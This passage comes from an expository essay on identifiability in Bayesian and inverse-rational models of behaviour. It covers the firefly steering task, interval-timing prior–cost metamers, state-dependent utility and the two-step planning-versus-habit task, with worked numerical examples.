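A person with the leaky memory from the table and the same uncertainty would travel more than 35 metres towards the target 20 metres away. The reversal is therefore fairly strong evidence for the slow-speed prior, although a weaker leak combined with greater uncertainty could also produce it.

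### Fitting the whole path

The stopping point is only a small part of what a subject does. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon and colleagues adapted inverse rational control to use every movement of the joystick. The original method, which Wu and colleagues designed for a few separate actions, divides beliefs into bins, which is impractical here because position, direction and speed all vary continuously.

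Kwon and colleagues instead described the belief as a best guess plus a measure of uncertainty, and updated both with a Kalman filter. In the simplest case, a subject moving in a straight line assumes that pushing the joystick by an amount a produces a speed of G × a, give or take random disturbances with variance q. The optic flow then gives a reading o, whose error has variance r. The filter combines the two:

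estimated speed = G × a + K × (o − G × a), where K = q / (q + r).

If the subject expects 1 metre per second, the reading is 1.4 and K is 0.75, then the estimate is 1.3. The uncertainty about position grows with every step because even the combined estimate has an error, with variance qr / (q + r). G, q and r are the subject's own assumptions, so they belong to theta. Steering in two dimensions makes the equations nonlinear, so Kwon and colleagues used an extended Kalman filter, which approximates them as linear at each step. They checked it against a more flexible filter and judged the approximation reasonable for this task.

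Each theta has its own best way of steering, and finding it takes a long training run. Repeating that run for every theta tried in the search would be far too slow, so Kwon and colleagues trained a single neural network to steer for all of them. It takes the belief and theta as inputs and outputs a joystick movement. During training, a second network estimated how much reward each movement would eventually bring, and the training algorithm adjusted the steering network towards movements with higher estimates. Every practice trial used a new, randomly chosen theta, so the finished network could imitate any agent in the class. A NeurIPS reviewer called this solution "clever and elegant". However, if the network steers badly for some values of theta, its mistakes may be wrongly attributed to the subject's beliefs when the model is fitted.

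The likelihood is also harder to calculate than it was for the food boxes. A researcher can record the subject's path and joystick movements, but not the noisy speed readings inside the subject's brain. Two subjects with the same theta could follow the same path and hold different beliefs about where they were. The method therefore uses a version of expectation-maximisation that averages over the readings the subject might have had. The expectation step draws 50 plausible sequences of readings and runs the Kalman filter on each to get a sequence of beliefs. The maximisation step adjusts theta to increase the sum, over all sequences and time steps, of

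ln O(reading | true state; theta) + ln π(action | belief; theta).

The term with O measures how plausible the readings are if the subject's senses are as noisy as theta implies. The term with π measures how well the resulting beliefs explain the joystick movements.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated subjects. With 500 trials of 5 to 15 time steps each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. The error in two of the parameters, the assumed joystick gains for moving forward and for turning, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, from about 3% with 10 trials to about 1% with 100. Real subjects perform the task hundreds of times, so a laboratory should be able to collect enough data for the method.

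As with the simulated foragers, however, all the subjects belonged to the model class, and the NeurIPS reviewers thought the paper was borderline without stronger experiments. Two wanted real data, and one predicted that neuroscientists were unlikely to be interested without it. That reviewer had also wanted a comparison with the simpler model from 2018, but accepted after the authors' reply that it would be little more than a sanity check on simulated data. On data from a real animal, the comparison could show whether the newer model's added complexity was worthwhile.

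### The first fit to monkeys

In the conference abstract *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen and Pitkow (2022) then fitted a model class of this kind to real data from monkeys performing the task. They report that it captured the animals' behaviour. In the best fit, the monkey valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, and it changed the weight it gave to optic flow when the joystick behaved unexpectedly.

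Both findings are plausible, but they could have other explanations. A monkey that dislikes turning might appear to value targets at the side less. The change in weight could be rational, since an animal that finds its joystick unreliable should assume a larger q, which raises K and makes it rely more on what it sees. But a parameter can also change between conditions because it compensates for something the model leaves out.

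Chen and Pitkow report no comparison between their rational agent and agents from outside the model class, such as one with a leaky memory or one that follows a simple steering rule without tracking its uncertainty. They do not seem to have published a full paper since. The evidence so far shows that a rational agent with false assumptions can reproduce the monkeys' steering, but not that it does so better than other kinds of agent.

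### A joystick that responds slowly

Subjects may also have false beliefs about how the joystick works. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) varied how quickly the joystick responded. With a time constant τ of 0.6 seconds, the joystick's position more or less set the speed, as in ordinary driving. With a τ of 3 seconds, it mainly set the acceleration, and steering felt sluggish, like driving on ice. The researchers adjusted the top speed so that reaching a typical target took about the same time in either case.

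Fifteen people each completed about 1,450 trials without being told how well they had done. On some trials, they saw optic flow but did not move. On others, they steered in darkness on a moving platform and had to rely on their sense of balance and the feeling of motion in their bodies. The remaining trials provided both. τ drifted from trial to trial, while the available cues varied at random.

On average, people stopped too early, at 88% of the target's distance with optic flow alone and 76% in darkness. This doesn't contradict the overshooting in the 2018 experiment. The platform could only move slowly and the trials were long, and in the earlier work undershooting also became more common when trials lasted more than about ten seconds.

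People also travelled further when τ was larger, as if they had not fully noticed the change. Stavropoulos and colleagues explained this with a prior belief about τ. In their model, a person combines that belief with evidence from the current trial:

ln(estimated τ) = (λ² × ln(actual τ) + μ) / (λ² + 1),

where μ is the mean of the prior on the logarithmic scale, and λ is the width of the prior divided by the width of the evidence. In darkness, the average fitted λ was 0.30, which gives the actual τ only 8% of the weight. If the prior is centred on the experiment's typical value of 1.8 seconds, a person with this λ estimates τ at 1.6 seconds when it is really 0.6, and at 1.9 when it is really 3. With optic flow, the average λ was 1.02, and the actual τ gets about half the weight.

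The researchers then used the estimated τ to reconstruct where each person believed they had stopped. The real stopping errors were correlated with τ, but the errors in the believed stopping points were not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fit chose the parameters to make those believed errors small. The comparison with other models is more informative:

- A person who always assumed the same τ would behave much like the real participants in darkness, but not when optic flow was available.
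- A person in darkness who reused the τ from the last trial with optic flow would make smaller errors than the participants did.
- A person who ignored τ and simply reversed the joystick at a certain distance from the target would make errors that depended on τ much more strongly than the real ones.
- A person whose prior shifted a little after every trial would fit the data as well as one with a fixed prior.

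The person who simply reverses the joystick has no belief about τ, so they are outside the model class. This makes the test stronger than the one reported in the monkey study. The experiment does not show whether people's expectations about the joystick are fixed or change with recent trials.

### A cursor moved by neurons

With a joystick, researchers have to infer what the subject was trying to do from how their hand moved. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, instead recorded tens of neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys, and a computer translated the activity directly into the movement of a cursor on a screen. The monkeys nearly always moved the cursor to the target they were given, usually in less than a second, but it often headed in slightly the wrong direction on the way.

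The experimenters chose the rule that moved the cursor:

x_t = A × x_(t−1) + B × u_t + b,

where x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the neural activity, and A, B and b are fixed numbers. Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey had its own version of this rule, with different numbers. A monkey needs some such rule because it sees the cursor with a delay of 100 to 133 milliseconds and has to predict where it is now. The recordings supported this. The monkeys' commands pointed towards the target more accurately when the researchers drew them from the cursor's current position than from the position the monkey had last seen.

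To find the monkey's version of the rule, Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey always tried to send the cursor straight to the target. They looked for the numbers in the rule that would make the monkey's commands point there, then tested the result on trials not used in the fit. The difference between the monkey's rule and the real one explained roughly 65% of the errors. Most of the errors therefore came from sensible commands for a cursor that worked slightly differently, rather than from random noise.

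Testing on new trials rules out overfitting, which is a risk because the model has many parameters, but it doesn't rule out a different systematic cause of the errors. If a monkey habitually approached some targets along a curve, a model that assumes it always aims straight would represent the habit as a false belief about the cursor. Golub and colleagues also changed the rule that moved the cursor, to see whether the fitted internal model would adapt to the new one. This test is useful because experience with the new rule should change a belief about the cursor but need not change a habit of taking curved paths.

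### Changing the conditions and fitting again

As with the lever, the researcher can look for signs that the model is wrong by refitting it with a different speed, joystick or set of cues and checking whether a belief assumed to be stable changes.

Suppose a subject has a slow-speed prior and underestimates every speed by 10%. A researcher who has not thought of this uses the Kalman filter model, knows that K is 0.75, and tries to explain the overshooting by a false belief about the joystick. When the joystick's real gain is 1, the fitted G is 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.9, and the model then predicts the stopping points perfectly.

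If the researcher doubles the joystick's gain without warning, the subject still underestimates speed by 10%. The fit is again perfect, but G is now 1.2. If G measured the subject's assumption about the joystick, the subject would have to have changed that assumption before they could have discovered that the gain had changed. That is impossible, so G cannot be measuring the assumption. The researcher could have found the problem without thinking of the slow-speed prior, by requiring a single value of G to explain both conditions and seeing the fit get worse.

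A parameter may also move because the subject has learned something, so the schedule of the changes matters. Alefantis and colleagues varied the joystick gain in their 2022 experiments. For people, the gain switched at random between trials, so nobody could know the next one in advance. For monkeys, it stayed the same for blocks of 500 trials. The researchers measured how well the monkeys compensated over the first 20 trials of a block, then the first 40, and so on, with the index

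(g − b/b₀) / (g − 1),

where g is the new gain relative to the old one and b/b₀ is how far the animal now travels for a given target, relative to before. The index is 0 if the monkey ignores the change and 1 if it compensates completely.

Under the Kalman filter model, a monkey with a K of 0.75 that still assumed the old gain would score about 0.82 immediately after a 50% increase in gain, because it could see that it was moving faster than expected. Its score should rise towards 1 as it learned the new gain. A gradual rise in the fitted G over the block would therefore be consistent with learning, but a sudden jump at the start would suggest that the model was wrong. Alefantis and colleagues also nudged subjects off course and thinned out the optic flow, and concluded from all three manipulations that both monkeys and people rely heavily on optic flow.

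Changing the cues requires more care, because some parameters should change too. Sparser optic flow makes speed harder to judge, so σm should increase and people should rely more on their prior. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* reports a monkey experiment that reduced optic flow fiftyfold, and cites evidence that untrained people rely more on a slow-speed prior when the flow is sparse. Only σp, the width of the prior, should stay the same. But the overshoot depends only on the ratio of σp to σm, so if both are free to change, the model can fit any overshoot in any condition. The researcher therefore needs a separate measure of σm, for example from a test of how well the subject can tell two speeds apart.

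This test applies to the joystick study. Because the cues changed at random and τ had the same distribution throughout, a person's prior belief about τ should have had the same mean whichever cues were available. Stavropoulos and colleagues let the fitted mean vary, and found that it was close to the true average in darkness but clearly different with optic flow. This suggests that the fitted prior reflects something besides the person's belief about τ, perhaps an error in judging speed by eye. Learning is an unlikely explanation, since the same people did all three kinds of trial in the same sessions.

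Eye movements offer a further check on the fitted beliefs. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020) found that people and monkeys kept looking towards the hidden target as they steered, and that those who tracked it better also navigated better. A researcher can therefore compare where the subject is looking with where, according to the fitted model, the subject believes the target is, and check whether the two still agree after the joystick or the optic flow changes. However, eye movements may help people steer as well as reflect their beliefs, because people steered less precisely when they had to keep their eyes still.

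## Timing an interval: when a belief and a cost predict the same action

People who steer past a vanished target may underestimate how far they have moved, as the slow-speed prior implies. Or they may know how far they have moved and find stopping short worse than going too far. Even if the task rewards both errors equally, subjects may mind one more than the other.

This ambiguity is easier to study in interval timing. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) analysed a task in which a person sees two flashes, then clicks a mouse when they think the interval between the flashes has passed again. The intervals vary from trial to trial within a range, such as 494 to 847 milliseconds. As with speed, a rational person combines their unreliable reading of the interval with a prior belief about which intervals are likely.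 The best response also depends on the person's cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed), which specifies how bad each error is.

### One shift with two explanations

Suppose the intervals average 700 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, and the person's reading of each interval has an error with the same standard deviation. In units of 100 milliseconds, both variances are 1. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the prior, x the reading, and n the variance of the noise in it. After the reading, the person's belief about the interval is a bell curve with

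mean = (n × m + v × x) / (v + n) and variance = v × n / (v + n).

If the cost is the squared error, the best response is the mean of the posterior. A person who correctly believes that the intervals average 700 milliseconds responds to a reading of 800 with 750. Someone who wrongly believes that the average is 600 responds with 700, and their responses to all other readings are also 50 milliseconds shorter than the first person's.

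Now suppose a person has the correct prior but minds overestimating more than underestimating. Their cost is exp(a × e) − a × e − 1, where e is the overestimate in units of 100 milliseconds and a is 2. A response that is 100 milliseconds too long has a cost of 4.4, and one that is 100 milliseconds too short has a cost of 1.1, so it makes sense to err on the short side. The expected cost is lowest when the average of exp(a × e) is 1. If the person's belief is a normal distribution, this happens when the response is below the mean by a/2 times the variance. Here the difference is 0.5 units, or 50 milliseconds.

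These two people give the same response to every reading. As with the two animals at the lever, the researcher has to change the conditions to tell them apart, and some changes are useless:

| Conditions | Shift from expecting shorter intervals | Shift from minding overestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Both variances 1 | −50 ms | −50 ms |
| Noise variance raised to 3 | −75 ms | −75 ms |
| Prior variance raised to 3 | −25 ms | −75 ms |

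Making the flashes harder to see doesn't help tell the two people apart. Worse evidence makes the first person rely more on their mistaken prior and the other person less certain, and therefore more cautious. With a prior variance of 1, these two effects are equal at every level of noise. Spreading the intervals more widely does help. The prior then carries less weight, so a mistake in its mean matters less, but the cautious person is more uncertain and leaves a larger margin.

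### Switching the belief and the cost together

In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used this ambiguity as an experimental tool. They call different pairs of a prior and a cost metamers if they lead to the same best response. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are lights that look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths.

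People may have separate internal models of the prior and the cost, or they may learn by trial and error which response works best for each reading, without representing either. Both kinds of learner would end up responding the same way. As Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) point out, the success of a Bayesian model does not show that people carry out the full Bayesian calculation, because they can reach near-optimal performance by other means.

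Sohn and Jazayeri therefore studied how people responded when the experiment moved from one pair to its metamer, which changed the prior and the cost but not the best response. This can separate the two kinds of learner, as the timing example shows. Suppose the intervals average 700 milliseconds and the scoring penalises overestimates, with a at 2. The experimenter then lowers the average to 600 and makes the scoring symmetrical. The best response to a reading of 800 is 700 milliseconds both before and after. A trial-and-error learner already gives that response and has no reason to change. A learner with separate models has to relearn both the intervals and the scoring. Their response rises to 750 for a while if they notice the new scoring first, or falls to 650 if they notice the shorter intervals first, and returns to 700 once they have learned both.

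Sohn and Jazayeri ran the test with human participants on interval timing and visuomotor rotation, two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. In visuomotor rotation, a cursor moves at an angle to the hand, and people have to aim to one side to compensate. The results supported separate models of the prior and the cost in the timing task but not in the rotation task.

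The positive result is the stronger of the two. Surprise might make any learner's responses more variable after a switch, but it would not obviously push them in a particular direction and then bring them back. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because people who updated both models at the same pace would look just like people with no models. In the example, a learner who is halfway through relearning both things believes that the average is 650 and acts as if a were 1. Each accounts for a shift of 25 milliseconds, so the response is still 700. Switching only the cost, which changes the best response, would show how quickly people learn the cost.

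Lengyel (2025) proposes a related test for neural recordings, in which the metamers are stimuli rather than pairs of priors and costs. If two different stimuli should leave an observer with the same posterior belief, neurons that represent this belief should respond to both in the same way. If they don't, the researcher may have the wrong model of how the observer interprets the stimuli. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand how neurons encode beliefs.

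### Probabilities and values that cancel

The timing example is a special case of a much more general ambiguity. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(state) × U(action, state).

If a researcher multiplies the probability of a state by some factor and divides all the utilities in that state by the same factor, each action's expected utility stays the same. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but rescaling them all by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of the actions. For any agent, countless other combinations of beliefs and values therefore predict the same behaviour. When decisions unfold over time, additional differences between reward functions can also leave behaviour unchanged.

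In the timing task, let the factor be exp(−s), where s is the interval in units of 100 milliseconds. Multiplying a bell curve of variance 1 by this factor lowers its mean by exactly 1. So a person who thinks the intervals average 600 milliseconds responds exactly like one who knows that they average 700 but cares 2.7 times as much about accuracy for every 100 milliseconds the interval is shorter. Acerbi and colleagues add another source of ambiguity, the person's assumption about how noisy their senses are. Multiplying the prior, this assumed noise distribution and the cost by three different functions of the interval leaves the best response unchanged as long as the product of the functions is constant.

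Economists and statisticians met the same problem when they tried to infer beliefs from bets. Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. They may think rain has a 50% chance and need the money equally in either case. They could also be an ice-cream seller who thinks rain has a 20% chance but needs the money four times as much on a rainy day, when there are no customers.

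The statistician Leonard Savage ruled such cases out by assumption. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, those preferences correspond to exactly one set of probabilities. The result assumes that an outcome's value does not depend on the state in which the person receives it. Describing the seller's prize more fully, as £10 on a day without customers, would conflict with another part of Savage's method. The method needs the person to consider acts that give the same prize in every state, and nobody can receive that prize if the customers come.

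Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) object in *State-dependent utilities*, first published in 1990, that even Savage's unique probability depends on which outcomes the researcher assumes have constant value. Suppose a euro will be worth either two dollars (strong) or one dollar (weak) next month, and a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the euro is strong and one that pays $100 if it is weak. A researcher who assumes that dollars have constant value will conclude that the person thinks the two cases are equally likely. But €100 is worth $200 if the euro is strong and $100 if it is weak, so the same person would value a ticket for €100 in the strong case twice as highly as one for €100 in the weak case. A researcher who assumes that euros have constant value would apply Savage's method just as correctly to the same preferences, and conclude that the person puts the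 chance of a strong euro at two in three.

Savage had noticed a similar puzzle in "small worlds", his name for simplified descriptions of a decision. Schervish and colleagues show that it is another case of two equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant. They also prove that a researcher can find a unique state-dependent utility by asking about hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the state and the prize. For example, the ice-cream seller could imagine that a fair coin decides between rain with £10 and sunshine with £10, and say how much more they value one than the other. Since the odds are known, the researcher can infer from the answer how the seller's need for money depends on the weather. This works only if people can judge such imaginary choices well. In a timing task, the researcher can similarly control how often each interval occurs,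 but has to assume that the person has learned the frequencies.

### How much behaviour is optimal for some prior

Even with a fixed cost function, it is often easy to find a prior that makes a person's behaviour optimal. The relevant result is the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which are plans for responding to every possible reading. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

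Suppose the interval can only be short or long, and a person can choose among four rules with the following average costs.

| Rule | Cost if short | Cost if long | Best when the believed chance of a short interval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | above 2/3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | below 1/3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | never |

Rule D is inadmissible because B is better in both cases. Each of the other rules is optimal for some value of p, the believed chance of a short interval. The expected cost is 4 − 3p for A, 2 for B and 1 + 3p for C, which gives the ranges in the table.

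Wald showed that this holds generally. If there are finitely many states and the set of achievable costs is closed and bounded, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior. Rules can be mixed at random, so the set of achievable costs is convex. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are optimal only as a limit. In the timing task with Gaussian noise and squared-error cost, a person who reports their reading and ignores the usual range is following an admissible rule. No Gaussian prior makes this rule exactly optimal, but the optimal rule approaches it as the prior widens.

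Finding a prior under which someone's behaviour is optimal may show little more than that no other rule would have served the person at least as well in every state. It does not show that the person holds that prior.

### Just-so stories and transfer tests

In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis criticise Bayesian models in general for this kind of flexibility. They argue that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods (the assumed relation between the world and the evidence) and utilities in many arbitrary ways to fit whatever data they obtain, which makes the models unfalsifiable. The just-so stories of the title are mathematical analyses that "can be used to explain almost any behavior as optimal". Bowers and Davis think psychologists should pay less attention to what a mind ought to do and more to biology, evolution and how the brain processes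 information.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which are usually meant to explain behaviour by the function it serves and seldom to show that people are optimal. Griffiths and colleagues also complained that the critics had not compared the Bayesian approach with specific alternatives. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) said that in practice modellers also treat a good fit as evidence of optimality. They returned to the Bayesian reader, a model of how people recognise words, and gave examples of modellers changing the likelihoods to fit the data while still claiming that people are near optimal.

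The reply from Griffiths and colleagues does not much help someone who wants to know what a particular person believes, because a functional explanation can be correct even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to the fitted prior. A better answer to the charge is to test whether a belief inferred in one situation also predicts behaviour in another. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed such a test in 2009 and called it Bayesian transfer.

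In the timing task, a researcher could train a person on two combinations of intervals and scoring, cued by colour. On blue trials the intervals average 700 milliseconds and the scoring penalises overestimates. On green trials they average 600 and the scoring is symmetrical. In both cases the person learns to respond to a reading of 800 with 700. The researcher then announces that green trials will use the blue scoring. Someone with separate knowledge of the intervals and the scoring should respond with 650 from the first trial. Someone who has only learned which response goes with which reading will start at 700 and need practice to improve. The prediction of 650 has no adjustable parameters, so a different response would count against the Bayesian explanation.

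In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) asked people to reproduce intervals from distributions that ranged from uniform to highly skewed or two-peaked, and also varied how the feedback scored errors. A single prior and cost can be adjusted to fit one condition, but fitting many combinations is harder if the prior must follow the distribution and the cost must follow the feedback.

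Transfer tests still depend on an assumption about what carries over. In the earlier table, widening the spread of the intervals separated the two people because the one with the mistaken prior still put the average exactly 100 milliseconds too low. Suppose this person instead distorts whatever distribution they learn by multiplying it by exp(−s). With a prior variance of 3, they will put the average 300 milliseconds too low and respond 75 milliseconds early, like the person who minds overestimates. As long as the intervals follow a bell curve, no change in their average or spread could then separate the two people. The researcher would have to use a distribution with a different shape, or change the scoring and assume that the person adopts it as their cost function.

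### Testing an experiment before running it

Acerbi and colleagues developed a way to find out in advance whether a planned experiment can recover a person's prior. The researcher first specifies a reference observer, a simulated person with a typical prior, cost function and noise levels. They then consider other observers who might produce similar responses. Over N trials, the log-likelihood of another observer falls short of the reference observer's by an average of

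N × Σ P(i) × D(i),

where P(i) is how often interval i occurs and D(i) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the responses of the two observers to that interval. If the shortfall is small even though the other observer has a very different prior, the experiment will not be able to tell them apart. The method samples many observers, favouring those with small shortfalls, and measures how much their priors differ from the reference observer's.

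For the timing task, Acerbi and colleagues compared several designs with 1,000 trials each. These are the estimated chances that each design would recover the prior for the short intervals most accurately:

| Design | Chance of being the most accurate |
|---|---|
| 500 trials with short intervals, 500 with long ones | 6% |
| 1,000 trials with short intervals only | 13% |
| As in the first design, but with feedback that encourages a narrow cost function | 2% |
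| As in the first design, but with the person's motor noise already known | 79% |

Sensory noise makes the same interval seem longer or shorter, and motor noise then shifts when people click. The basic design does badly because both kinds of noise make the responses vary in nearly the same way. A fit can therefore attribute too little of the variation to sensory noise and too much to motor noise. To reproduce the balance between prior and evidence seen in the responses, it must then make the prior too narrow as well. If it halves the sensory noise, for example, it must also halve the width of the prior. Measuring the motor noise in a separate experiment removes most of this problem.

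Under a narrow cost function, all but the smallest errors are about equally bad, so the best response is close to the most probable interval instead of the average one. The width of the cost function is itself hard to infer, and mistakes about it distort the fitted prior. Acerbi and colleagues suggest that earlier claims about which cost function people use in interval timing need independent checks.

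They reached a more encouraging conclusion about the slow-speed prior. In their simulated experiment, an observer judged the speed of high-contrast and low-contrast stimuli, with twice as much sensory noise at low contrast. The method recovered the shape of the prior quite accurately, even when the observer's assumption about the noise could differ from the real noise. This gives some support for using such a prior to explain why people steer past a hidden target. However, the simulated observers' costs depended only on the error, measured on an internal scale, and not on the speed itself. The analysis therefore excluded observers who care more about accuracy at some speeds than at others. The behaviour of such an observer could exactly match that of an observer with a different prior.

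Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, asked which Bayesian models researchers can recover from behaviour. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, a 2025 preprint, is less pessimistic than most earlier work about recovering the prior, the likelihood and the cost. But some pairs of beliefs and costs predict exactly the same actions as others, so researchers can tell them apart only if they limit the priors and costs they consider or have data from suitable combinations of conditions.

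The suitable conditions depend on which explanations are being compared. Changing the noise did not distinguish the two people in the timing example. However, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) used several levels of perceptual uncertainty to separate prior beliefs from the cost of effort. It also used its model to help design the experiment.

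A simple case shows why this can work. Two people have to move an object to a target, and both expect short distances, with priors centred on zero. One has a prior variance of 1 and a cost equal to the squared error. The other has a prior variance of 3 and an added effort cost of half the square of the distance they move the object, so they move it only two-thirds of the way to where they think the target is. If the noise variance is 1, both move the object half the distance they see. If they see the distance almost perfectly, the prior hardly matters, so the first person moves the object nearly all the way and the second moves it about two-thirds of the way.

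## The two-step task: when a misunderstanding looks like habit

In the timing task, the researcher had to decide whether a false belief or an unusual cost explained the person's behaviour. Both explanations assume that the person works out the best response. People may instead repeat whatever was rewarded before. Psychologists usually study this possibility with the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*.

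Each trial starts with a choice between two symbols, X and Y. X usually leads to a blue screen and Y to a green one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other's screen. Psychologists call the usual result a common transition and the unusual one a rare transition. Each screen offers two more symbols, and each of these four pays out money with its own probability. The payout probabilities drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

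Suppose someone chooses X, lands on green through a rare transition, and wins. A person who understands the task will conclude that green is worth reaching and that Y leads there more often, so they will probably switch to Y. A person who repeats rewarded choices will choose X again. The first strategy is model-based, because it relies on an internal model of the task, and the second is model-free. Many psychologists treat model-free learning as a description of habit, though some dispute this.

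### The weight between planning and habit

In a simplified version of the task, each screen offers a single symbol. Let V(blue) and V(green) be the person's estimates of the chance of winning on each screen. A planner values X at

0.7 × V(blue) + 0.3 × V(green),

and values Y with the two numbers swapped. A model-free learner ignores the screens and keeps one running value for X and another for Y, moving the value of the chosen symbol up after a win and down after no win. The hybrid model of Daw and colleagues combines the two strategies:

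value of a symbol = w × planned value + (1 − w) × model-free value.

A softmax then turns the values into choice probabilities. The parameter w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a purely habitual agent.

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people about 200 trials each. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, which pure planning could not explain. The effect was stronger after common transitions than after rare ones, which pure model-free learning could not explain. The median fitted w was 0.39, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two strategies.

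Researchers still interpret intermediate weights as evidence of a mixture. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of alcohol use disorder, interprets an average weight of 0.63 this way. Psychiatric researchers also compare groups, for example to find out whether people with compulsive symptoms plan less.

### A planner who looks half habitual

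A person might always plan but think that the green screens they reach from X and from Y are different places, each with its own chance of winning, and make the same mistake about blue. This is understandable in a task made of abstract symbols, especially if nobody has explained why rare transitions happen.

Suppose all this person's estimates start at 0.5, and each result moves the relevant estimate halfway towards 1 (a win) or 0 (no win). They choose X, land on green and win. Their estimate for "green from X" rises to 0.75, which raises the value of X to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575. The value of Y stays at 0.5, because they think Y leads to a different green screen. So they tend to choose X again. A planner with a correct model would value Y at 0.675 and tend to switch.

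With a temperature of 0.1, the chances of repeating the first choice are:

| Last trial | Correct planner | Model-free learner | Mixture with w = 0.5 | Planner who separates the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win after common transition | 73% | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Win after rare transition | 27% | 92% | 68% | 68% |
| No win after common transition | 27% | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| No win after rare transition | 73% | 8% | 32% | 32% |

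The last two columns are identical. A researcher who fitted the hybrid model to these percentages would conclude that the person was half habitual, although habit played no part in their choices.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) tested two other misunderstandings in a conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* They simulated 1,000 planners of each kind over 1,000 trials. One kind believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of anything they reached through it. If Y is the unlucky symbol, these planners weight the value of blue by 0.7 when they consider X but by only 0.15 when they consider Y. They weight the value of green by 0.3 for X and 0.35 for Y. A win on blue therefore makes X much more attractive relative to Y, while a win on green has little effect on their preference. Since these planners mostly choose X, on average they repeat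 their choices more after wins, as a habitual agent would.

The other kind of planner learned four times as fast after common transitions as after rare ones, as a person might if they thought rare transitions were glitches. A win after a rare transition therefore gave these planners little reason to switch their first-stage choice. The standard analyses wrongly classified both kinds of planner as mixtures of planning and habit.

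### Explaining the task better

In a blog post also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare recount that they designed a two-step task to study habits and found negative effects of reward, which neither strategy could explain. They decided that their participants must have misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. One version involved a magic carpet and the other a spaceship.

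The poster compares the fitted weights with those from the original experiment and from a much larger replication by Kool and colleagues (2016), published in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*

| Experiment | People | Median w | Range for the middle half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
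| Spaceship | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

Feher da Silva and Hare published the full study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

Kool and colleagues had also found in simulations that planning does not lead to better choices in the original task. This makes lasting misunderstandings more plausible, because someone with a false idea of the task would see little sign of the mistake in their winnings.

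The increase in w is large, but the groups who heard the stories were small, and a vivid story might correct people's beliefs and also make them more willing to plan. The result has also proved hard to repeat. When another team gave the magic carpet story to 59 people, the participants' choices again looked like a mixture of planning and habit. Leaving out everyone who had failed a comprehension question made little difference.

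### Patterns that no weight can produce

The planner who separates the routes matches the half-habitual mixture only if the researcher looks back just one trial. Suppose each chooses X twice, first landing on blue and winning, then landing on green and winning nothing. The mixture chooses X a third time with probability 0.59, and the planner with probability 0.73. The second result cancels the first in the mixture's model-free value of X, but the planner applies it only to green, so its value for blue stays high.

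A fit might hide some of this difference by adjusting w or the learning rate, so a pattern that the hybrid model cannot produce at any parameter value would be more convincing. The second choice provides one in the full task, where each screen has two symbols. In the hybrid model, this choice depends on what the person has won on that screen before, not on how they got there.

Suppose a person reaches green from X, tries one of the two symbols and wins. With the same learning rate and temperature as before, the hybrid model predicts that they will choose that symbol 92% of the time on their next visit, whether they arrive from X or Y. The planner who separates the routes will choose it 92% of the time when they come from X, but only 50% of the time when they come from Y. No value of w would produce that gap, so a researcher who found it would know that the person was outside the model class,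 even without knowing what the person believed.

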